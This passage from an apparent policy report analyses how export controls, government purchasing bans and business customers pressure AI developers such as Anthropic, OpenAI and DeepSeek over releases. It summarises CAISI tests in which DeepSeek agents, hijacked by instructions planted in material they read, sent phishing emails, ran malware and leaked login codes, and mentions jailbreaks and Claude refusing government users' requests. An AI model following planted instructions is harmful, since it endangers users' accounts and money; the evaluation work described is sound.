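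OpenAI explained its reasons publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), calling the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It objected to this kind of process becoming the default. Altman told employees much the same in private, according to The Information.

The limits lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on July 9, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House said the timing was up to OpenAI.

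It is unclear whether the government's involvement made GPT-5.6 itself any safer. Altman said on CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI did not respond to a reporter's request for more information in time for Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). OpenAI may have changed the safeguards, or only the launch plan.

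### How much the threat of an order explains

OpenAI presumably agreed because it had just watched Anthropic lose its best model. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the Fable 5 episode told Axios. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before June 12. Anthropic could therefore reasonably have thought an order unlikely, but OpenAI could not think so two weeks later.

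A rough calculation shows why a threat could work. Suppose that refusing a request leads to an order with probability p, that the order would keep the model off the market for D days, and that accepting a limit for d days removes the danger. If every lost day costs the same, the developer does better by accepting when

p × D > d

OpenAI's limits lasted 13 days and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18. Based on those durations, accepting the limits made sense only if OpenAI thought an order was at least 72% likely. But on June 26 nobody at OpenAI knew that Fable 5 would be back within a week. If the company feared a 60-day ban, a 22% chance would have been enough. The real threshold was probably lower still, because a limited preview brings in some revenue and is less disruptive than withdrawing a product people already rely on.

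The calculation assumes that accepting the request removes the danger of an order, which was far from certain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on the day of the preview, complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do before it could widely release a model this capable. A developer that expects an order whatever it does has little reason to accept a burdensome limit first.

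There is also evidence that a threat is not enough. Lutnick told Amodei that the letter was coming, but Anthropic kept arguing. It may not have understood the stakes, since Amodei seems to have realized only when he received the letter that the models would have to go offline. However, the White House says it had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company that the administration linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

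Anthropic quickly cut off that company, a global telecommunications firm. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that it did so without any threat of export controls. If the White House is right, Anthropic complied with this request under threat but refused the next. In both versions, Anthropic agreed to give up one customer but would not give up a product that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. What Anthropic stood to lose by complying, C in the inequality, seems to have mattered at least as much as the threat.

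The cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 also differ in several other ways that could explain why one company refused and the other agreed:

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Withdraw a model already on sale | Begin with a small group of customers |
| Time to respond | 90 minutes according to Anthropic, several hours according to officials | About a month of previews and talks before launch |
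| Stated reason | A reported jailbreak, which Anthropic considered trivial | Cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos |
| Relations with the administration | Bad, with a court case over the "supply chain risk" label | Cooperative |
| Earlier order against an AI model | None | The Fable 5 controls, still in force |

The two cases differ importantly in the reasons given. Anthropic could dispute Amazon's finding, and many experts agreed with Anthropic. In OpenAI's case, a source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI could hardly dispute those, because its own launch post called the model competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on one test of exploiting software flaws.

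The role of politics is harder to assess. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the export controls proved that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, while Sacks insisted that the earlier dispute had nothing to do with the controls. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) notes that the restriction on GPT-5.6 bears on whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The restriction suggests that the administration was worried about powerful models in general, but it does not show that the two companies were treated alike. OpenAI got a month of talks and a request, while Anthropic got an ultimatum and an order. Anthropic had also filed for a share offering, which gave it another reason to make peace with the administration once the controls were in place.

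OpenAI might have accepted some limits anyway. It had been working with the administration since before the action against Fable 5, and it described a phased release as part of its own response to uncertainty about the model's abilities. The cap of around 20 companies is the limit most likely to have resulted from pressure, because OpenAI had not expected it and publicly said it disliked the arrangement.

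The threat of an order probably helped. The best evidence is that Altman told staff agreeing was the quickest way to a wide release, which implies that refusing would have led to a longer delay. But he might have said the same if the company had simply expected officials to cooperate more slowly, and the two cases differ in too many ways to show how large the effect was. A better test would compare two requests to the same company, with similar notice and evidence, one made when an order was available and one when it was not.

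Even if threats work, not every agency can rely on them. AISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it cannot issue orders, so its private warnings depend on persuasion unless Washington backs them. The American threat could also weaken. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable 5 letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic complied at once, and the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. If a developer persuaded a court to block a similar order, developers would have less reason to comply with the next private request.

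Threats may also make developers less forthcoming. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 order could discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government. That would seriously hurt agencies that depend on voluntary access. Anthropic responded to the order by promising more access, but it was negotiating the return of its best model at the time. A developer with a model still in testing could instead show officials as little as possible.

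## Government buyers

A government that cannot stop a release can still refuse to use the model. CAISI does not make that decision, so its warning has to reach an official who controls what government staff use or what the government buys, and that official has to think acting on it is worth the disruption.

### From a warning to a ban

In a US agency, the chief information officer usually decides which software runs on official computers and can block a product within hours. Contracting officers can decline to renew a contract, and the government can end most federal contracts early for its own convenience. The Department of Homeland Security can issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies, and the president can tell every agency to stop using a product immediately.

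They have three main tools:

- A device ban removes an app from official phones and computers, or blocks it on official networks. Staff can still use it at home.
- An approved-product list tells agencies what they can buy without running a full review of their own. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, keeps lists of suppliers with prices and terms already agreed. Agencies can sometimes still buy a product that GSA has removed, but it takes more work.
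- A contract clause extends a ban to private companies. It can stop a contractor from supplying the product to the government, from using it in government work, or both. Main contractors often have to put the same clause in their subcontracts.

A ban can spread quickly through government when the president orders it. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. At least four agencies acted on that instruction rather than on a test result. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the next week, and Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks for all its staff.

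### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute behind Trump's instruction is the strongest test so far of what a government can get from an AI developer by refusing to buy. It began over contract terms. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while they were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

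The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and the department had identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

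Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the next day, and the company received the formal designation on March 4. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment, a four-page memo. On the day the designation arrived, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon canceled them. But in the California case, the government's lawyers argued that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Judge Rita Lin replied that this was because she had temporarily blocked the government's measures.

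Anthropic has lost its Pentagon work. The Pentagon at one point reported that it had moved two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere. By September 10 its technology chief said it had moved 90% of its classified work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The rest was due to move by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In mid-October Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defense contractor Palantir, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so Sankar had some interest in saying that the change went smoothly.

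Anthropic has kept both restrictions. It also went on releasing models, including Fable 5 in June, while the designation was in force.

### How far the ban reached contractors

Hegseth's announcement on X barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would stop a boot manufacturer that supplies the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a broad order.

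The formal designation under the defense procurement law was much narrower. It barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. But on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies.

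Contractors could therefore choose among several versions of the ban. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other AI suppliers. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. Their commercial positions probably explain much of the difference. Microsoft had a large business outside the Pentagon to protect, while Lockheed Martin gets most of its revenue from the US government and had little to gain from arguing.

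The Justice Department's position in court was closer to Microsoft's. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers said the designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude commercially or in work for other agencies. A contractor could even use Claude under an ordinary license to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the project.

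Contractors still had reason to be more cautious than the law required. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's wider ban by quietly giving its next contracts to other companies. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Private customers with no government work were also worried.

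### Where the litigation stands

The litigation continued after the ruling of August 27, 2026, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws and Lin could rule on only one of the designations. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted at the time that the other case was still before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252, the defense procurement law | Section 4713, the 2018 supply chain security law |
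|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| While the case was pending | Judge blocked the designation in March | Court left the designation in force in April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Latest step | An appeal by the government was expected | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

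Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that Section 3252 applies to an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, and that a supplier does not become one by openly insisting on contract terms. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law much more broadly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's political views. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In their view, a supplier can "manipulate" a system without meaning harm. CCIA, a technology trade association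 that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It regards the ruling as a threat to any contractor with restrictive license terms. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in dissent, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion.

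The Pentagon's ban therefore stands for now. After the split preliminary rulings in April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts and that defense contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the department, but that both could continue their other work. GSA had restored Anthropic to its purchasing lists on April 3. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September Lutnick suggested Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk.

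The ban may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, pressure from government buyers may not always make models safer, because a buyer could treat a safeguard that safety testers want as a defect. Suppose CAISI warns that a model helps with cyberattacks, and the developer responds with a filter that also blocks some of the military's own cyber work. The Pentagon could then treat the filter as a supply chain risk, though it would probably ask for an exemption first. The court did not consider a case like this.

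### DeepSeek and Kaspersky

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Within about two weeks, Texas, Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices. Officials were mainly worried that the company's app and website sent users' data to China. The bans came months before CAISI published its critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

The bans were sensible protection against that risk, because officials cannot paste confidential documents into an app they cannot open. But they gave DeepSeek very little reason to change its releases. The app was free, so the company presumably earned almost nothing from these governments, and the bans did not affect people who ran the open-weight model elsewhere. DeepSeek published improved models in March and May.

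The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, had a wider effect. Antivirus software can read nearly everything on a computer, and US officials feared that the Russian government could use Kaspersky's products to spy. The General Services Administration removed the company from its approved lists in July 2017. On September 13, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find the software and start removing it within 90 days, and Congress wrote a ban into law that December. The contract clause that followed also barred contractors from using Kaspersky's products to develop what they delivered to the government.

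Private retailers followed the government's lead, sometimes before the formal ban. Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's software a few days before the September directive, when the government's suspicions were already public, and Office Depot stopped shortly after it. Both shops also sold rival antivirus programs, so dropping one brand cost them very little.

Kaspersky said in its legal challenge that federal agencies' licenses were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of its annual US sales. Its North American sales nevertheless fell by 8% in 2017, while its worldwide revenue rose by 8%. The company offered its source code for outside review and moved the processing of many customers' data from Russia to Switzerland. These product changes did not persuade the US government to lift the ban, and were presumably meant to keep Kaspersky's other customers.

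### When a government buyer has influence

A government's influence as a buyer depends on how much of the developer's revenue it provides, how much it relies on the product, and how easily it can switch to another.

| | Anthropic and the Pentagon | DeepSeek and governments that banned it | Kaspersky and US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | About 0.15% directly, much more through contractors | Probably close to zero | About 0.03% of US sales |
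| Dependence on the product | High at first | Very low | Low |
| Freedom to switch | Good, but moving took about seven months | Complete | Good, with many rivals |
| Developer's response | Kept its restrictions | Kept releasing models | Opened its code and moved data |

The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in about half a day. Its revenue was much lower when it refused Hegseth's terms, but even then the agreement was a small part of its business.

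The threat to Anthropic's sales through contractors was far larger. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50% to 100% of what it earned from defense contractors and related clients. Anthropic was seeking an injunction and had a strong incentive to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the estimate. In April the D.C. Circuit gave the harm less weight, describing it as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

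Suppose the loss would have been $3 billion and agreeing to the government's terms would have made it 50 percentage points less likely. Agreeing would then have averted an expected loss of $1.5 billion, more than the $1.05 billion cost of a four-week delay in the earlier example. A designation that reaches contractors could therefore change a release decision, even though the government's own purchases are much too small to do so.

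Anthropic still refused, for several plausible reasons. It said that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose" of the company, so giving way would have done it much more harm than losing some sales. It could also expect the courts to reduce the damage, and Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. If Anthropic had believed that in February, Δp would have been close to zero. But Hegseth had told the company that it could avoid the designation by agreeing, so it probably thought that agreeing would work.

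The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also made its threat to leave less convincing. It gave itself six months to do so, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that time. In April, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos. The Pentagon became less dependent on Claude over the summer, and Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on its main AI platform on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A threat to leave would have been more credible then than in February, but the Pentagon had already moved most of the work off Claude and had little left to withdraw.

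Government buyers have more success with smaller requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, which required little of the company and raised no question of principle. The fix made Claude more permissive for one customer, but an agency could ask for a stricter safeguard in the same way.

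### Protecting the state without changing the release

A ban on official use works well when the danger comes from the government's own use of a product, for example because it leaks data or gives unreliable advice, but it does almost nothing about the danger from other people using it. A criminal can use a model to break into a government network even if the model isn't installed there. If CAISI warns that a model is unusually helpful to attackers, removing it from government computers does not stop attackers from using it, and may take a useful tool away from the people defending the network.

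Even a product that threatens its own users can stay on sale for years after a government has protected itself. The US government banned official use of Kaspersky's software in 2017, but Americans could legally buy it until 2024, when the Commerce Department issued an order prohibiting new sales.

Separate government versions make it even easier for a developer to satisfy officials without changing the public model. Anthropic already sold the Pentagon dedicated models, called Claude Gov, whose safeguards and usage terms differed from the commercial version's. If an agency asks only for its own copy to be safe, the developer can fix that copy and release the public model on schedule. To affect the public release, the agency would have to agree to buy only if the developer fixed the model for all customers, and be ready to go without it if the developer refused.

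## Business customers and their regulators

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Businesses bring in far more, so in principle they could pressure a developer in ways the Pentagon could not. But a business usually has easier ways to protect itself than giving up a model, and the developer may never notice them.

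### How a company handles a warning

A warning may reach a company through its security team, its lawyers or a worried board member. The security team first has to find out whether the company uses the model. This is difficult because staff may use personal accounts and suppliers may have built the model into their own software. The team then checks what the model can access. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours can do much less damage than an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that reads incoming email and makes payments.

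Business customers' lawyers ask whether using a model could break a law or a contract, and they tend to be cautious. After the government acted against Anthropic, major law firms told clients with government contracts to audit their use of Claude and prepare alternatives, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Some companies could not tell what removing Claude would involve. Trade associations told the court they did not know whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale that contained code written by Claude.

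The company then has four main choices:

| Choice | Cost to the customer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | Moving to another model, plus any payments still due | The whole contract |
| Delay or shrink the purchase | A slower or smaller project | Part of the revenue |
| Add controls | Staff time and engineering | Usually nothing |
| Carry on | The risk itself | Nothing |

Suppose an insurance company has an agent that reads customers' emails, and a warning shows that attackers can take control of it by hiding instructions in a message. The company estimates a 2% chance each year of an incident costing $20 million, an expected loss of $400,000. Having staff approve every payment would cost $100,000 a year and remove three quarters of the risk, for a net gain of $200,000. Moving to a safer model would cost $250,000 and remove 90% of the risk, for a net gain of $110,000 in the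 first year.

The company would therefore add the approval step and keep the model. Only $100,000 of expected loss would remain, so switching would no longer be worth the cost. Switching would have been the better choice only if it had cost less than $160,000. The warning has helped the insurer, but the developer keeps its contract and has no reason to change anything.

The cost of switching models depends on the customer. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, describes the cost of moving between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as "minimal" in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* (2026) reported that Microsoft, which owns a stake in Anthropic, told the court that government suppliers would face significant costs to remove Anthropic's software and that some might have no alternative.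 Both could be right, because a programmer can change coding assistants in an afternoon, while a contractor that has built Claude into a product has to test the product again.

Contracts also limit how quickly customers can respond. If contracts last a year and renewals are spread evenly, only about a quarter of customers will decide whether to renew in any three months. The rest are committed to paying unless they have a right to leave early. A warning therefore has the most influence over unsigned deals.

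### How Anthropic's customers reacted to the designation

Many of Anthropic's customers had nothing to do with the military when Hegseth announced on February 27, 2026 that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts, according to court statements by its executives excerpted in The Standard (2026). Negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total ran into trouble. Judge Lin later said three deals worth more than $180 million had fallen through just before closing.

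Other customers kept Claude but reduced their commitment. A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, citing the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's lawyer told the court on March 10 that a pharmaceutical company had asked to shorten its contract by 10 months and that a financial services company had paused negotiations over a $50 million contract. However, the executives' written statements gave $15 million for a paused contract. These may be two separate deals, or "fifteen" may have been misheard as "fifty".

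Some potential partners demanded a right to end their contracts unilaterally. A developer that agrees loses nothing at first, but the next warning becomes more threatening because the partner can leave at once.

The executives had reason to gather the worst cases because they wanted an injunction, but they also had to reassure customers. Four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left "the vast majority of our customers" unaffected.

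The two accounts are compatible, because Amodei described the designation's legal scope and the executives described what nervous customers did. Anthropic's estimate of billions in lost revenue depended on how broadly customers interpreted the government's measures. A loss that large became less likely once the government conceded that Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis. The individual cases are better evidence of harm than the estimated total. Lin found the evidence of harm "concrete" and "non-speculative".

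Ramp's payment data give a very different impression. The company publishes a monthly index of the share of American businesses on its platform that pay for each developer's products. Before the dispute Anthropic was already growing fast, from 16.7% in December 2025 to 19.5% in January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. The index then developed as follows:

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
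|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35.4% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April, original method | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April, revised method | about 38.5% | about 39.6% |
| May, revised method | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| September, revised method | 43.8% | 40.6% |

March is the best test, because the designation took effect early in the month and Lin did not block it until March 26. Anthropic's gain that month was its largest on record. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian concluded in *What drives AI adoption?* that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that this made the government's threat much less credible.

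In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time. By then the pressure had eased. On April 6, the government told the court that agencies had restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate its services, according to Mondaq (2026).

Ramp later changed its method, which moved the date Anthropic overtook OpenAI to May. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* had reported OpenAI's objection that its big business deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". The objection was only partly fair, because Ramp also counts invoices. But when Ramp revised the index to capture more spending by large companies, OpenAI gained most. The changes for May in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* imply that OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April. Anthropic's rapid growth is much better established than the date it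 took the lead.

Ramp's customers are also not typical. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that companies that choose its platform may be more likely to adopt AI. The published categories do not list defense contractors separately, though the designation threatened them most.

Even if the sample had included every company, the index could not show that the designation did no harm. Anthropic gained 2.8 percentage points in January and 4.9 in February, so its March gain of about 6 points could have been 8 without the designation. The dispute may also have attracted some customers who admired Anthropic's position, which would have hidden the loss of others.

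The index also counts customers and ignores how much they spend. The financial technology company that halved its contract would still count as one paying business. In September 2026, the median business that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, according to Ramp (2026). At that rate, a company with 100 employees pays about $19,000 a year for all its AI products. Replacing $180 million of annual revenue would take more than 9,000 such companies. But losing the three deals would hardly move an index of tens of thousands of businesses.

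In June, the government's export controls kept Anthropic's best models off the market for more than half the month, yet the company's share in the index rose by 1.4 points. Subscribers kept paying, and older models remained available. If the index didn't register that disruption, it could easily have missed a few large customers leaving in March.

Ramp's figures for spending on tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, are more sensitive but also need care. Among companies that use Ramp to track this spending, Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% in the week ending September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations, to 60.5% four weeks later. This is weak evidence that customers were again unmoved by the designation, because OpenAI's share fell mainly as a result of cheaper tokens. OpenAI's average price fell by 42% over the same period, while customers used about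 27% more of its tokens.

Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that Anthropic probably lost some large deals because of the designation, while most ordinary businesses remained customers. Those losses would not have been enough to change a release. Even if all $180 million had depended on a delay, it would have covered the cost of less than five days of the four-week delay in the earlier example, which uses Anthropic's revenue from later in the year.

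The designation is also an imperfect guide to how customers would treat a warning from CAISI, because customers were afraid of the government and a safer version of Claude would not have reassured them. In October, Anthropic still told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the disclosure shows that the concern remained but not how many customers shared it.

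### CAISI's warning about DeepSeek

CAISI's report on DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, is closer to a warning a business might receive about how a model behaves. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers ran the models locally rather than through the developers' online services.

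A business can keep its data out of China by running DeepSeek's open-weight models itself or renting them from an American host, but any weaknesses in the models will remain.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of whether agents could be hijacked by malicious instructions planted in material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Ticong adds that one DeepSeek model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

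The second finding was that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

A business has more reason to act on the hijacking result than on a warning about jailbreaks, because hijacking puts its own money and passwords at risk. A jailbreak mostly helps an attacker harm someone else. The company that bought the model may be embarrassed if its public chatbot is involved, but it bears little of the wider damage. Customers therefore have little reason to act on warnings that a model helps attackers, since they would pay for a safer replacement while strangers received most of the benefit.

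The announcement also mixed test results with promotion of American AI. In it, Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The test figures may be sound, but a buyer could reasonably wonder whether the department would have publicized similar results about an American company.

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek's V3.1 also received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. Both figures cover periods before the report came out, so they don't show whether customers ignored its warning, although people sometimes treat the growth in downloads as evidence that they did.

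Later data show limited but growing use of Chinese and other open-weight models by American businesses. Only 0.3% of the businesses in Ramp's index paid DeepSeek directly in September 2026. Many more could have used its models through platforms that host several developers' models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for such platforms in June, up from 4.5% in January.

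The platform figure is only a rough guide because these services also host American models, and it misses companies that download a model for free and run it on their own computers. Most of the platforms' customers seem to add cheap models to what they already have, since 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These customers can give DeepSeek harmless jobs, such as sorting documents, and withhold their login details from it. That would be a sensible response to CAISI's hijacking results, although Ramp's data doesn't show how many companies do it.

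These figures begin months after the report, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind. Many American companies may have distrusted Chinese suppliers already. But the figures do show that DeepSeek had little to lose, because if only a few businesses in a thousand pay the developer directly, losing them all would barely affect its next release.

### Germany's warning about Kaspersky

CAISI's announcement described a risk but included no advice for businesses on what to do. By contrast, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), recommended that users replace Kaspersky's antivirus software with other products. It issued the recommendation on March 15, 2022, three weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

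The BSI worried, much as US officials had in 2017, that the Russian government could force the company to attack its customers, or could use the company's systems without its knowledge. The agency did not ban the software or announce that it had found a back door. It also told businesses to plan the replacement carefully, because removing the old program before a new one was ready would leave them exposed.

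Kaspersky called the BSI's warning political and asked a court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on April 1, and a higher court rejected the company's appeal on April 28. German law allows the BSI to warn the public about security gaps in products, and the judges accepted that doubts about a manufacturer's trustworthiness could count as a gap.

Businesses were still free to keep Kaspersky's software. But a manager who kept it and then suffered an attack would have had trouble justifying the decision, especially since replacing an antivirus program is routine and there are many alternatives. Some partners that faced no technical risk also left. The football club Eintracht Frankfurt ended its sponsorship deal with Kaspersky almost immediately.

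This warning could lead customers to leave without improving the product, because the BSI objected to the company's exposure to the Russian state, which no software update could fix. In the inequality, Δp was close to zero even where customers were leaving. An agency that wants a developer to change an AI model would need to give advice as clear as the BSI's about a fault the developer can repair, and say what result in a new test would be good enough.

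### Financial regulators

Banks have to pay attention to their regulators, but not to CAISI. In 2026, several financial regulators warned about frontier AI and cyberattacks. *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a series of these warnings from shortly before OpenAI released the model.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that frontier AI was exposing existing weaknesses in cyber defenses. Australian regulators warned that flaws that might have taken experts months to find could now be found and exploited in minutes. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He called on financial institutions to get better at fixing vulnerabilities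 and recovering from attacks, and to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. Three European Union authorities had suggested their own measures earlier in the summer.

The advice that Pinsent Masons reports is for firms to strengthen their defenses, not to stop buying the models. Refusing to buy them would protect a bank from attackers no better than it protects a government. Bailey raised the question of releases with governments, not firms, complaining that many countries had no protocols for managing how advanced models are developed and released.

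Warnings like these can also increase a developer's sales, because evidence of what a model can do may give businesses a reason to buy it. On August 27, more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter urging businesses to make cyber defense an immediate priority and to use frontier AI for it. That advice may be right, but it also promotes products that some of the signatories sell. OpenAI separately announced subsidized access for defenders to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

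A financial regulator can turn advice into a duty in several steps:

1. It publishes the advice. A firm that ignores it has not necessarily broken a rule.
2. Supervisors use the advice when they check compliance with a broader rule. British banks, for example, must be able to keep important services running through severe disruption, and a bank that had ignored a warning about AI-assisted attacks would struggle to show that it was ready.
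3. The regulator makes demands of a particular firm. The FCA can require an independent review at the firm's expense, restrict its business or fine it.
4. The regulator writes the measure into its rules, so that it applies to every firm.

The second step is weaker in the United States, where banking regulators adopted a rule in 2021 confirming that their guidance does not have the force of law. Examiners can still object to practices they consider unsafe.

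These duties can also fall on individuals. In 2022, British regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The next year, one of those regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure TSB managed a supplier properly. Someone in that position has a strong personal reason to record what the bank did about an official warning. The easiest thing to record is usually a new control, so the developer may still lose nothing.

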